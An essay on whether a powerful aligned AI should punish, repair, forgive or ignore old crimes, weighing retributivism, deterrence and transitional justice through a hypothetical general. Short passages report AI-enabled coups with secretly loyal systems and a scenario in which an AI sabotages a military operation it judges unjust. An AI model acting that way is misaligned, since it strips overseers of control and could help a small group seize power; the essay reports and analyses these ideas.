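# Should a powerful aligned AI punish, repair, forgive or ignore past wrongs?

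## The question and the terms it needs

A powerful aligned AI is a system that can enforce decisions across a whole society and whose aims are good, or at least match those of the people it serves. When such a system comes to power, there will already be unsolved murders, massacres by governments that have since fallen, and land that families lost by force generations ago. The question is whether the AI should punish the people responsible, repair some of the damage, forgive, or leave the matter alone. No system with that much power exists yet, but countries coming out of war or dictatorship already face these choices with much weaker means.

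In a hypothetical case, a retired general, now 80, had 300 prisoners killed forty years ago, and nobody could prove it. An AI has now proved it by searching the archives and analysing the remains found so far. The general is no danger to anyone. Some relatives of the dead want him in jail, some want the graves found, and some want to be left in peace.

### What changes when an AI holds power

Courts and governments have always had limited power to do justice. They cannot prevent most crimes directly, they lose track of old facts, and they sometimes face offenders too strong to arrest. A powerful AI would loosen these limits.

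Punishing a murderer may prevent later murders by deterrence (making people expect a penalty) or by incapacitation (making a person unable to offend, as a prison does). An AI that could detect a planned killing and step in beforehand would have much less use for either. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to bring superhuman powers of information and enforcement to legal institutions, and thinks these powers will both strengthen and undermine the rule of law. Prevention on that scale would also restrict people's choices. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold wonder whether people would want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines limit their options so smoothly that nobody notices.

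A powerful AI could also recover old facts. Witnesses die and papers burn, which is one reason many legal systems stop prosecuting lesser crimes after a fixed number of years. AI has begun to reverse a little of that loss. A photograph from 1941 shows a German soldier about to shoot a kneeling Jewish man in Ukraine, and for decades nobody knew either man's name. The historian Jürgen Matthäus identified the gunman as Jakobus Onnen, a former teacher. Face-recognition software then matched family photographs to the picture with 99% confidence, according to JNS's *AI facial recognition helps identify Nazi gunman in Holocaust execution photo*. Onnen had died in 1943, and the victim has still not been identified.

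Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes a search through a much larger record, from a police raid in Rio de Janeiro that left 122 people dead in October 2025. The prosecutors' files held about 4,000 hours of body-camera footage, which would have taken one person nearly six months to watch nonstop. The organisation trained AI models to look for covered lenses and for scenes that stayed still too long, and documented more than 250 camera obstructions. It found no footage of a killing, and only 23% of the officers had worn cameras. An AI can find only wrongs that left evidence, and people often preserve evidence poorly. In OHCHR's *States must prioritise documentation in transitional justice processes*, the UN expert Bernard Duhaime warned that those who deal with the aftermath of atrocities still treat recording and archiving evidence as an afterthought. The general's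 case is favourable because its proof is complete.

When a dictatorship ends, its officers often still command troops, and a new government may have to promise them safety to get them to leave office. An AI that controlled enforcement would not need to bargain. But resistance also protects innocent people, and a police force of AI systems might have no members who would refuse an unlawful order. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that governments answer partly to the soldiers and officials who refuse such orders, as several South Korean commanders did in the constitutional crisis of 2024.

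Better prevention takes away one reason to punish the general, but proof and overwhelming force remove the obstacles to punishing him. Governments have often left old crimes alone because they had no choice, whereas an AI would be able to act and so would have to decide whether to.

### Whose aims, and who gives the orders

"Aligned" can describe two very different systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates misalignment as departure from a set target, such as the intentions of a user or developer, from misalignment as harmful results. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and only alignment with values requires a system to tell right from wrong. An AI that carries out its owner's intentions perfectly can still do wrong if those intentions are wrong.

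If the general's old allies owned the AI, the archives would stay shut, while his enemies might have it jail him along with every clerk who worked for him, and call that justice. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group could use such a system to seize a state without winning human supporters. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them, or the heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into the systems they sell. Price and Vold fear being at the mercy of another tribe's AI, and add that people could not trust their own tribe's AI either if they had taught it that some suffering does not matter. The moral puzzle about the general arises for an AI with good values, but the partisan AI still matters because people outside the controlling group may be unable to tell which kind they face.

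It also matters who makes the decision. An AI may serve human courts by finding evidence, while a prosecutor brings the charge and a judge passes sentence. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, finds that judicial systems around the world are already adopting AI and that individual judges often use it ad hoc. Or an AI may act on its own judgment and arrest the general or spare him. Kolt expects that AI agents will come to make and enforce law, and sees this as a problem for legal theories that base institutions' legitimacy on their human origins. Legitimacy can mean the right to rule or judge, or people's belief that a body has that right, and an AI might have one without the other.

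Other arrangements fall between those two. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* makes the case for AI that helps unasked, like a lorry driver who stops at a crash. Such an AI might report the general's crime without being asked and leave the rest to a court. Going further has risks even when the AI is right. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an AI reasonably concludes that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president denounces the company that built it, and the military switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

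### Ways to respond

Justice is backward-looking when the wrong itself justifies the response, whether or not any good comes of it later. Punishment is the usual example. Philosophy Now's *On Retributive Punishment* says that retributive justice would demand that the criminal suffer today even if the universe were going to end tomorrow. Retributivism, the view behind that demand, is that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or lose something in proportion to their wrong, and that this is a reason to punish them. Consequentialism is the view that only results justify an act, including punishment. Repair can also be backward-looking. A thief, for example, owes the money back because he took it.

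Punishing someone means imposing a loss on them for what they did. Repairing a wrong means giving something to the victims or their heirs, such as money, an apology or a body to bury. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) applies theories of justice to harms from AI systems. It contrasts punitive justice, which imposes penalties from outside, with restorative justice, which aims at mutual recognition and healing. It also discusses transformative justice, which tries to change the conditions that made the harm possible.

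Forgiveness means giving up resentment or a claim against a wrongdoer without denying the wrong. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2026) distinguishes it from exoneration, which clears a person who did nothing wrong, and from excuse, which reduces responsibility. Forgiveness also doesn't require forgetting, because the record can stay accurate and complete. A person or body needs what philosophers call "standing" to be entitled to blame, punish or forgive a given wrongdoer, and an AI may well lack the standing to forgive the general on behalf of 300 dead prisoners.

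To ignore the wrong, the AI only has to take no action, and it need not say anything about guilt. It could also combine responses, for example by finding the graves and publishing the general's name but letting him live out his life at home.

Countries have developed tools for these purposes, known as transitional justice, which they use to deal with large-scale abuses after war or dictatorship. *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* (Teo, 2025) lists trials, amnesties, truth commissions, lustration and reparations.

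A trial can come decades after the crime. In 2025 a court in El Salvador sentenced three former officers, aged 85, 91 and 93, over the killing of four Dutch journalists in 1982. The court cut their terms from 60 years to 30 because that was the maximum when the killings took place. According to the Associated Press' *El Salvador court sentences 3 ex-military officers over killings of Dutch journalists*, the men will probably die in custody. The general could expect a similar outcome.

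An amnesty is a legal bar on prosecuting specified people or acts. It may be blanket or conditional on something such as confession. After apartheid, South Africa offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes. Unlike forgiveness, an amnesty is a legal act, so victims may still resent someone who can no longer be prosecuted.

A truth commission is an official body that investigates and reports on past abuses without convicting anyone. The UN-sponsored commission in Guatemala estimated that around 200,000 people were killed or disappeared in the 1960–1996 civil war. The search for the disappeared is still going on thirty years after the war, according to AFP's *UN group probing civil war disappeared asks Guatemala to open military sites* (2026).

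Reparation is redress to victims or their heirs, such as money, property, an apology or labour. In 2025, a Colombian court convicted seven leaders of the former FARC guerrilla army over the kidnapping of more than 21,000 people. AFP's *Ex-FARC leaders search Colombian graveyard for conflict victims* (2026) describes them looking for missing victims as part of their sentence.

Vetting means removing people from public posts, or barring them, because of their past conduct or membership. In Eastern Europe it is called lustration, and vetting that covers many people without due process is a purge. Czechoslovakia passed a law in 1991 that kept former secret-police collaborators and senior Communist officials out of many state jobs. Vetting would not affect the general, because he holds no post.

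### Kinds of past wrong

The general belongs to the simplest kind, crimes by people who are still alive. A court could try him tomorrow.

Many wrongs were done by or to people who are now dead. Onnen and the slave traders of the eighteenth century can no longer be punished, but repair may still be possible. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) names colonisation and slavery among the injustices people typically associate with reparations. Someone then has to decide who pays reparations and who receives them.

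Other acts were lawful at the time, and people came to see them as wrong only later. Price and Vold give slavery, child labour in factories and smoking in restaurants as examples. An AI with better moral judgment than ours might add things that most people now do without much thought. *Justice at the Singularity*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests factory farming. Punishing such acts would hold people to a rule that did not exist when they acted. The Salvadoran court showed a related concern when it kept to the 1982 maximum sentence. The danger is worse with lock-in, which means fixing a value or institution so firmly that later people cannot change it. An AI that locked in a mistaken view of some once-lawful act could go on punishing it indefinitely.

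The remaining kind is wrongs that people commit to gain control of AI, such as by stealing a model or staging a coup with its help. The AI might owe its power to such a wrong, and would then be judging the people who gave it that power. Many of these wrongs have not happened yet, so the prospect of punishment could affect whether they do.

This question differs from the one raised by Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that often comes up alongside it. In the version in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a lawless superintelligence wants to have come into existence as early as possible, so it threatens brutal punishment for those who knew it might exist and did not help. Failing to help is hardly a wrong like the general's, and the threat serves only the AI's interests.

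One act can fall under more than one heading. If an emergency decree had authorised the killings, the general could plead that he obeyed the law at the time. The graves will still be there after he dies and can no longer be jailed.

### What people have written about it

Very little writing addresses the question directly. *Justice at the Singularity* does so in a few hundred words, imagining an AI that can establish the truth about the past with near-certainty. It predicts that people with guilty secrets will fight the AI's rise, but reaches no firm view of what justice would then look like. *For with what judgment we shall be judged*, a LessWrong essay, is about how the future will look back on people working in AI safety. One reader replied that they doubted the matter would come up, because a superintelligent civilisation would no more judge us morally than we judge our four-legged ancestors.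 Neither the essay nor the reply offers much argument.

The closest scholarly work is by Fenwick and colleagues, who worry that digital records never fade and that AI keeps feeding them into new decisions, so that the effects of a sentence continue after it ends. They propose that old records should lose weight with time and that people should be able to have past assessments of them reviewed. They also point out, in a remark that applies to any AI judge, that engineers can build a model in which a classification expires, whereas nobody can make a human judge stop weighing what she remembers. However, they are mainly concerned with people who have served their sentences, and the general has served no time.

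Work on AI in transitional justice mostly treats AI as a tool for people to use. Impunity Watch (2025), an organisation that works with victims of violence, mapped more than 40 initiatives across four continents and found no shared ethical standards among them. Bouchebel (2026), in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, still saw more questions than effective results for victims.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the philosophy of punishment and from countries that have gone through political transitions. But those countries' governments worked under limits that a powerful AI would loosen, so an amnesty that kept the peace with a well-armed junta may be a poor guide for a ruler whom no junta could threaten. How victims feel about an amnesty, or about the discovery of a long-sought grave, may be more relevant to an AI.

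There are four positions on what the AI should do with the general, and some are compatible. Someone who rejects punishment, for example, may still want the graves opened.

- Punish him, because he deserves it.
- Do not punish him, because an AI that can prevent future harm gains nothing by making an old man suffer.
- Establish the truth and repair what is still repairable, with room for forgiveness by those entitled to give it.
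- Leave the old wrong alone, because reopening it would do more harm than good or is none of the AI's business.

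## The case that wrongdoers deserve punishment

A retributivist would send the general to prison because he had 300 people killed, even if nobody became safer as a result. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is one of the view's best-known defenders. In his encyclopedia article *Retributivism*, he recalls that for much of the twentieth century most educated people thought the view was dying out, and that it revived in the century's last three decades.

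### What retributivists believe

Positive retributivism is the view that guilt is itself a reason to punish. Negative retributivism holds that a court may punish only the guilty, and never by more than the crime warrants, but still needs a further reason to punish, such as deterrence. A negative retributivist would agree that the general has lost his right to stay out of prison, but would ask what good prison would do. If an AI already prevents such killings, it may do very little. So the case for punishing him depends on the positive view.

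Positive retributivists disagree about how much weight to give desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) places Moore's claim that the offender's desert is what justifies punishment at the strong end. At the weak end is the view that punishing a wrongdoer has some value of its own, which other considerations may outweigh. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* attaches conditions even to the "pure" view, on which guilt is enough to give a reason for punishment, assuming that a legitimate authority exists and follows a fair procedure.

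Retributivists distinguish punishment from revenge. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people who take revenge enjoy the other person's suffering, while someone who punishes for the sake of justice need not feel anything. Moore concludes that making victims feel better is no part of retributive justice, and that the state should punish the guilty even if every victim wants mercy for them. The relatives who want to be left in peace would then have no veto over the general's trial, and those who want him in jail would have no special claim to one.

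### Kant's island and other test cases

Immanuel Kant gave the most famous statement of the positive view, which Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints. Kant imagines a people on an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He writes that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that everyone receives what his deeds deserve and "blood guilt does not cling to the people". If they let him live, Kant argues, they share in the injustice.

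On the island, there will be no society left for the execution to protect, so anyone who still thinks the murderer should suffer must think so because of what he did. An AI that prevented nearly all serious crime would put a whole country in a similar position, with little left to deter. But Kant's murderer is already in prison, whereas no court has tried the general.

Kant held that punishment must follow from the crime alone, regardless of any benefit to society, because nobody may use a human being merely as a means. He therefore refused to let a condemned man escape execution by submitting to dangerous medical experiments, however much doctors might learn. But he also thought that people have a duty to forgive one another and that nobody may punish out of hatred.

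The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a modern case of this kind. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to attack anyone. She could send him to live on a tropical island, provided he regularly puts on prison clothes for a film that convinces the public he is serving hard time. If the trick stays secret, it deters others just as effectively as a real sentence would. Most people still feel that he ought to get something worse. Moore argues that the retributive principle best explains such judgments, and that this counts in its favour. John Rawls defended his principles of fair distribution partly in the same way, by showing that they fit our considered judgments about particular cases.

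But these judgments may come from bad motives. Friedrich Nietzsche traced the wish to punish to fear, envy, cruelty and resentment. Moore replies by imagining that he himself had done something horrible. He hopes he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome punishment. Such guilt is not cruelty towards anyone else, and he thinks it condescending to hold other people to a lower standard.

This is a good reply to the charge of sadism, but it does not fully justify prison. I may demand things of myself that other people may not force on me. It is also unclear why someone who already feels crushing guilt needs a sentence as well. Kolber (2018), in *Punishment and Moral Risk*, suspects that many real wrongdoers never feel they deserve punishment, because they understand their own reasons too well. Jeffrie Murphy, who had defended retributivism, later wondered whether a kinder, less angry man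 would have found it so attractive.

### How people choose sentences

Moore's argument assumes that ordinary people care about desert for its own sake, and psychologists have tested this. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, gave 336 Princeton students a short description of a crime and asked how severely the offender should be punished. Some versions varied how much punishment he deserved. For example, an embezzler might be sending the money to his company's underpaid factory workers overseas, or spending it on a lavish life and gambling debts. Other versions varied facts that matter for deterrence. Deterrence calls for a heavier penalty when a crime is hard to detect, or when the sentence will be widely publicized, because more potential offenders will hear of it.

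The students' average sentence rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale of severity when the offender deserved more punishment. The facts about detection and publicity made no difference.

In a second experiment, with 329 students, the researchers made both contrasts sharper. The students gave the offender who deserved less punishment three or four weeks in jail and the one who deserved more about a year, and again ignored deterrence. The researchers then asked 96 of them to sentence the same man twice more, once based on desert and once based on deterrence. The average sentence barely changed under desert, from 3.8 to 3.7, but rose to 4.8 under deterrence, whatever the facts of the case. The students seem to have taken deterrence to mean simply more punishment.

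People's stated motives did not match the sentences they gave. In the third experiment, 351 students said they supported both theories, and they wanted the company to spend more on preventing similar crimes than on catching the culprit. But they sentenced him according to desert alone. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar gap in two studies with nationally representative samples. Participants supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected what those laws led to.

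*Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), by the same three researchers, reports the finding closest to the general's case. They varied how likely an offender was to commit similar crimes again, and this did not change the sentences people chose. If that holds outside the laboratory, people would still want old offenders punished after an AI had made them harmless. An AI that tries to learn what people value would also reach one answer from the reasons people give and another from the sentences they choose.

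The 2002 experiments are good evidence that people punish because they think wrongdoers deserve it, but they have limits. The crimes were embezzlement and toxic dumping, which are far from mass murder, and the students could choose only how harsh a penalty to give, with no option of repayment or an apology instead. The experiments are also very weak evidence that people are right to punish for this reason, because a widely shared intuition can be wrong. Kolber points out that many slaveholders surely had the intuition that slavery was part of the natural order.

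Carlsmith and colleagues suggest a practical reason to follow the intuition anyway. If courts keep departing from people's sense of justice, the law loses moral credibility and fewer people obey it willingly. But this argument defends desert by its results, which Moore rules out. It would also apply less to an AI that could prevent crime whether or not people respected the law.

### Attempts at a deeper justification

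*Retributive Desert as Fair Play* (2015) argues that state punishment is too serious to rest on intuition alone. It favors basing punishment on a theory that Herbert Morris published in 1968. According to this theory, living together benefits everyone, but only because most people restrain themselves. A criminal takes the benefit without restraining himself, which gives him an unfair advantage over those who obey the law, and punishment takes that advantage away.

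This works well for tax fraud but badly for murder, since most people have no wish to kill and so give up nothing by refraining. It also ranks crimes wrongly, because a swindler may gain much more than a man who kills in a rage. And if the general served a dictatorship, it is hard to say which fair scheme of cooperation he was cheating. What he did to 300 prisoners seems a much better explanation of why he deserves punishment than what he took from everyone else.

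Jean Hampton returned the focus to the victim. She argued that a wrongdoer acts as his victim's lord, treating the victim as an inferior whom he may use as he likes. Punishment defeats the wrongdoer and so corrects his false claim to be worth more than his victim. Her argument fits the general rather well, since he disposed of prisoners as though they counted for nothing and got away with it for forty years.

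But a public verdict and compensation would also affirm the prisoners' worth, so Hampton still has to explain why the general must suffer. Critics add that defeating a wrongdoer shows only that this particular wrongdoer lost. The objection is stronger if an AI does the punishing. Hampton wanted the victim to defeat the wrongdoer, either directly or through an agent such as the state. If an AI far stronger than everyone defeats the general, that shows the AI's power but doesn't make it any clearer that he and his victims are equals, unless people accept that the AI acts for the victims.

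Antony Duff's theory gives suffering a more definite purpose. He sees punishment as a message of censure meant to bring the offender to recognise what he did and repent. A prison term or community service keeps his attention on the crime, and by undergoing it he makes a kind of apology to those he wronged. The philosophers Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard reply that harsh treatment hinders repentance, because people who feel cast out are less likely to see themselves as redeemable. Duff himself accepts that it is unclear why the message needs hard treatment. Some retributivists have therefore retreated to the view that wrongdoers deserve censure, while any suffering needs a separate justification. On that view, an AI that published a full and accurate finding against the general would already have given him most of what he deserves.

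Moore dislikes theories of this sort because they make punishment a tool for sending messages, and a shaming ceremony could send the same message without prison. He thinks the guilty deserve to suffer, whether or not their suffering serves any further purpose. By contrast, *Censure Theory and Intuitions about Punishment* argues that censure best explains the intuition that a state always has some reason to punish the guilty in proportion to their guilt. I find neither view fully convincing on why wrongdoers should be made to suffer as well as blamed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia likewise treats censure as much easier to justify than suffering.

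### From desert to enforcement by an AI

Kant, Moore and Duff were all writing about human states. Their view nonetheless supplies the start of an argument about AI:

1. People who commit serious wrongs deserve punishment.
2. Desert does not lapse with time.
3. States leave serious wrongs unpunished mainly because they lack proof, power or money.
4. A powerful AI would lack none of these.
5. So a powerful AI should punish the wrongs that states have left unpunished.

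If wrongdoers do deserve punishment, despite the doubts above, whether time changes what they deserve depends partly on what makes someone blameworthy. Moore describes three accounts. The usual one in English and American law bases blame on both the wrong done and the person's state of mind when doing it. Another considers only the state of mind. On both, the general deserves today what he deserved on the day of the killings, because forty years have changed neither what he did nor his state of mind when he did it. The third account bases blame on a person's lasting character and treats a bad act only as evidence of it. On this account, the general may now deserve less if he has truly become a different kind of man.

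Many retributivists also want the person they punish to understand the sentence as condemnation, so it might be impossible to punish a general with advanced dementia, even if he once deserved it. Kolber argues that retributivists should count everything a person has done and suffered over his life, since a man who has already suffered terribly may deserve no more suffering. Many retributivists resist this, because it would let people use good deeds to offset the punishment for later crimes. Courts have also had the excuse that nobody could compile such a record. A powerful AI might be able to, but only by watching everyone's life very closely.

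States often choose to hold back from punishment, so weakness may not be the main reason they leave wrongs unpunished. Prosecutors give one offender a lighter sentence in return for evidence against two others, and most retributivists accept this. Governments grant pardons, and courts may free a guilty person because the police broke the law to catch him. An AI with perfect records and unlimited force would still face each of these reasons for restraint.

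An AI helps the retributivist most in answering the objection that punishment is too expensive and does too much harm. American states spent more than $51 billion on corrections in 2015, money that could have gone to schools or medical research. Trials also convict innocent people, officials abuse the power to punish, and prisoners' families lose their support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that desert alone could justify all this, without large benefits from preventing crime. Punishing one more person is much easier to defend when the courts and prisons are already running and paid for. A powerful AI might make courts and prisons cheap to run and convict fewer innocent people. The philosopher Victor Tadros also objects that retributive punishment makes citizens work for a goal they may not share, but this objection would be weaker if machines did the work.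 The general's family would still suffer just as much, however, and the danger of abuse would grow with the AI's power.

### Who has to act on desert?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Duindam gives an example. Alfred robs a Walmart, and his neighbour Bertold finds out and locks him in the basement. Bertold has proof, he is strong enough, and he already owns the basement, so the obstacles that hold states back don't apply to him. Bertold has still done something outrageous. Kant would agree, since he wanted a court to apply the law of retribution and expressly excluded private judgment.

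David Dolinko made the same point with an example about inheritance. A father leaves nearly everything to a worthless son and a pittance to a loving one. The loving son deserves at least half, but nobody may take the money from his brother and give it to him. So someone can deserve something that I have no right to give him. Retributivists answer that the worthless son keeps his right to the money, whereas a murderer has forfeited his right not to be punished. This is a fair explanation of why somebody may punish the murderer, but it doesn't establish who may do so.

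Retributivists disagree about who has the right to punish. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke thought that without a state the right belongs to the victim, and that people hand it over when they form a state. Duff thinks only the state may punish crimes, because it speaks for the whole community. Others hold that anyone has some entitlement to punish a wrongdoer, and that only political considerations take it away. On most of these views, an AI that simply had the power to punish would be in Bertold's position. Showing that wrongdoers deserve punishment does not settle whether the AI could acquire the authority to punish them.

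Being allowed to punish is different from being required to. Moore believes that desert gives the state a duty as well as a right. Kant's islanders must also have a duty, since they would share in the guilt if they sailed away without punishing. But few retributivists think the duty is absolute. If it were, every plea bargain and pardon would be wrong. It is also hard to argue that everyone who could punish has this duty, because then Bertold would have been obliged to lock Alfred up.

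The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its fifth line. If the AI is a legitimate authority, or is controlled by one, the general's guilt gives the AI a reason to punish him, which it must weigh against other reasons. An AI that served a human court might fulfill its whole duty by handing over the evidence.

### The problem of proportion

Retributivists need to say how long the general's sentence should be, because they think punishing someone too much wrongs him in much the same way as punishing an innocent person.

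Part of the answer is a ranking of crimes, on which people agree surprisingly well. Research by Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban, which Kolber discusses, suggests that people in different cultures rank petty theft below sexual assault and sexual assault below murder. It is harder to decide how much punishment each crime deserves. One country might give a thief a month in prison, a rapist six years and a murderer fifteen. Kolber imagines another that gives the thief twenty years, the rapist sixty and the murderer death. The second country's sentences are plainly monstrous, but we can't show that from the ranking alone, because both countries rank the crimes correctly.

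Real countries differ a great deal as well. According to figures Robinson and Kurzban collected, American offenders served an average of 29 months after conviction in 1999, compared with five months in the Netherlands and 140 in Colombia. Some of that difference may reflect different mixtures of crimes, but there is no accepted method for deciding which country's overall level of punishment is right. More computing power would not obviously help, since an AI could predict how each sentence would affect the general and still not know which one he deserves.

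Kant tried to anchor the scale of punishments by matching each punishment to its crime, though not always literally. He thought a nobleman who insulted a poor man should have to apologise in public and kiss the man's hand, because the nobleman could easily pay a fine and the humiliation resembles what he inflicted. For murder, Kant saw no substitute for death. But the general killed 300 people and can die only once, and Kant forbade adding torture to an execution. Anyone who insisted on a punishment that matched 300 deaths would be heading towards endless punishment. Moore does not require such matching, and thinks a retributivist can demand proportion and still believe that nobody deserves death at the hands of the state.

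Another response, called limiting retributivism, is to accept that desert sets only a rough range and to choose a sentence within it on practical grounds. On this view, if the general is harmless and nobody needs deterring, he should get the shortest sentence in his range. That might be very short, although comparison with other prisoners is a reason to lengthen it. If an ordinary murderer serves fifteen years, it would be strange to give less to a man who had 300 people killed.

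A prison sentence can be measured by its length or by its effect on the offender. Ten years might take all of the general's remaining life, but a much smaller share of a forty-year-old's. Kolber compares a man who commits a computer crime from a beach house in Malibu with one who commits the same crime while confined in quarantine. The same prison term takes far more freedom from the first man, yet most people would want their sentences to be equal. Courts can partly defend equal terms on practical grounds, because offenders would exaggerate their sensitivity and officials might abuse the power to adjust sentences. An AI that could measure suffering accurately would remove some of those difficulties, and retributivists would then have to decide whether they want offenders to suffer equally.

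### Kolber's argument from moral risk

Kolber argues that the doubts about each of the retributivist's claims accumulate. To punish someone because he deserves it, you must believe several contested claims at once, and you can easily be confident of each one without being confident that all of them are true.

Take five beliefs that the AI would need in the general's case, and treat his factual guilt as certain:

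- People have the kind of free will that desert requires.
- Serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and not merely to hear that they did wrong.
- The AI can judge what he deserves in the light of his whole life.
- The authority that sentences him has the right to do so.
- The sentence is not too heavy.

Suppose the AI is 90% confident of each of the five beliefs, assuming the ones before it are true. Its confidence in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it punished him, there would be a 41% chance that the punishment was undeserved or otherwise unjust. Scholars often put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or 95%. To reach 95% overall, the AI would have to be about 99% sure of each belief, including the one about free will, which philosophers have disagreed about for centuries.

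Kolber's own list has nine items, including whether the accused did what the prosecution alleges. Someone 95% confident of each item should be only 63% confident of all nine, if the items are independent. At 99% each, the figure is still only 91%. An AI would mainly bring better evidence to the general's case. But even if it proved the facts with complete certainty, leaving the other eight items at 95%, the 63% would rise only to 66%.

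Retributivists have several replies. The legal theorist Larry Solum objected that the beliefs are not independent, so Kolber cannot just multiply them. Kolber's answer is to ask how confident someone is in each belief, assuming the earlier ones are true, which makes the multiplication valid. Solum's point still affects which numbers to use, because someone who accepts free will may find the other beliefs much easier to accept. With 90% confidence in free will and 98% in each of the other four beliefs, the combined confidence is 83%, well above 59% but still short of the criminal standard.

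Another reply is that the criminal standard of proof applies to facts, and that courts set it so high partly to make up for moral doubts they cannot remove. Kolber sees some sense in this: if you have lost your keys in one of nine rooms and can search only one, you will search it very carefully. But this care can raise overall confidence only so far. If confidence in everything else needed to justify punishment is 75%, proving guilt to 99% leaves the total at about 74%.

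I think the best reply is that letting a mass murderer go free is also an injustice. Kolber assumes that punishing someone who does not deserve it is much worse than sparing someone who does, as in William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A retributivist could reject that assumption for crimes as grave as the general's. If she is 59% confident that he deserves punishment, punishing him makes sense only if wrongly punishing him would be less than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly sparing him. If it would be ten times as bad, she needs to be about 91% confident.

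Most retributivists cannot easily accept the lower figure, because they think punishing too little is a much smaller fault than punishing too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that punishing too little wrongs anyone in particular. Kolber thinks this is less of a problem for people who punish for the sake of results, because they expect real harm from punishing too little as well as from punishing too much. For a pure retributivist, the only thing wrong with punishing too little is that the wrongdoer doesn't get what he deserves. If an AI were unsure of the five beliefs, publicly censuring the general would be safer than imprisoning him, since the AI could name him as a murderer without having to be right about whether he should suffer or for how long.

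## The case against punishing once harm can be prevented

Retributivists see something good, or at least just, in making the general suffer. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, would have called the suffering one more harm. Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that judges acts by their effect on total happiness. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of a 1789 book, Bentham wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that a state should use it only to prevent some greater evil. If an AI could prevent the greater evil without punishing anyone, Bentham's reason for punishing would no longer apply.

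### What punishment is for

Bentham described four situations in which a state should not punish. Punishment is groundless if the act did no harm on balance. It is inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm, for example because legislators set the penalty only after the act. It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, and needless if something less harmful would work just as well. His example of needless punishment was jailing people who spread bad moral ideas, when other writers could refute them. The same principle makes punishing murderers needless if a machine can prevent murders just as well with less harm.

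When punishment works, it deters people from offending, incapacitates the offender, or reforms him so that he no longer wants to offend. Bentham thought deterrence the most important, because a crime that only one person has committed may tempt many others.

An AI that could stop crimes directly would weaken all three reasons. Prison protects people from a violent man by confining him, but an AI that could intervene wherever he went would protect them while he lived at home. Reform would still be useful, because a man who no longer wants to kill needs less watching, but teaching or treatment may achieve it better than prison. The philosopher Derk Pereboom doubts that punishment improves adults much, since most already understand the moral code they broke. In any case, the general is 80 and has no soldiers to command, so neither reform nor incapacitation is a reason to jail him.

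Prevention also does harm, and Bentham's test requires us to count it. He included the frustration of people who obey a law among the harms that law does. Relatively few people go to prison, whereas a system able to stop every killing might have to watch nearly everyone. Punishment is needless only if prevention does less harm, and for a whole society that is far from obvious. This objection makes little difference in the general's case, because jailing him would not let the AI watch anyone less.

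### The arithmetic of deterrence

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) sets out thirteen rules for fixing penalties. A penalty must outweigh what the offender gains from the crime. It must be heavier if he is less likely to suffer it, but it should never be heavier than these rules require.

In modern notation, suppose a crime is worth *G* to the offender, and the courts punish a fraction *p* of those who commit it with a penalty *F*. Someone who weighs the risk will hold back only if *pF* is greater than *G*, so *F* must be greater than *G/p*. If the crime is worth 100 and the courts punish one offender in ten, the penalty must be above 1,000. If they punish 95 in 100, it only has to be above about 105.

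Better detection can't bring the penalty needed to deter a crime below 100, because even an offender who is certain to be caught keeps the 100 he gained. Prevention can lower it further by making attempts less worthwhile. If the crime succeeds a fraction *s* of the time, an attempt is worth *sG* on average, so the penalty only has to exceed *sG/p*.

| Chance the crime succeeds | Chance of punishment | Penalty must be above |
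|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100% | 95% | 105 |
| 50% | 95% | 53 |
| 1% | 95% | 1 |
| 0% | 95% | 0 |

The last row is the core of the case against punishment by a powerful AI. If a crime cannot succeed, nobody gains by attempting it, and the state needs no penalty.

The calculation assumes that people know their crimes will fail and act on this knowledge. Bentham insisted that everyone calculates, even madmen, which is hard to believe of a man who tries to kill someone in a rage. But an AI that stopped him would protect his victim whether he had calculated or not. A more serious problem is that prevention may be incomplete. An AI might stop shootings in the street but keep out of people's homes to respect their privacy, so violence at home would still need penalties. A cautious state might also keep its criminal law in force in case the AI broke down.

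None of this gives much reason to punish the general. Bentham thought a penalty had to be heavier the later it came, but a man of 80 has few years left to lose for something he did 40 years ago. Imprisoning him could deter only other officers, and an AI that controlled enforcement would not let an officer have 300 prisoners killed. But people who act before the AI has power might behave better if they expected it to punish them later.

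### Forum debates about an AI that punishes

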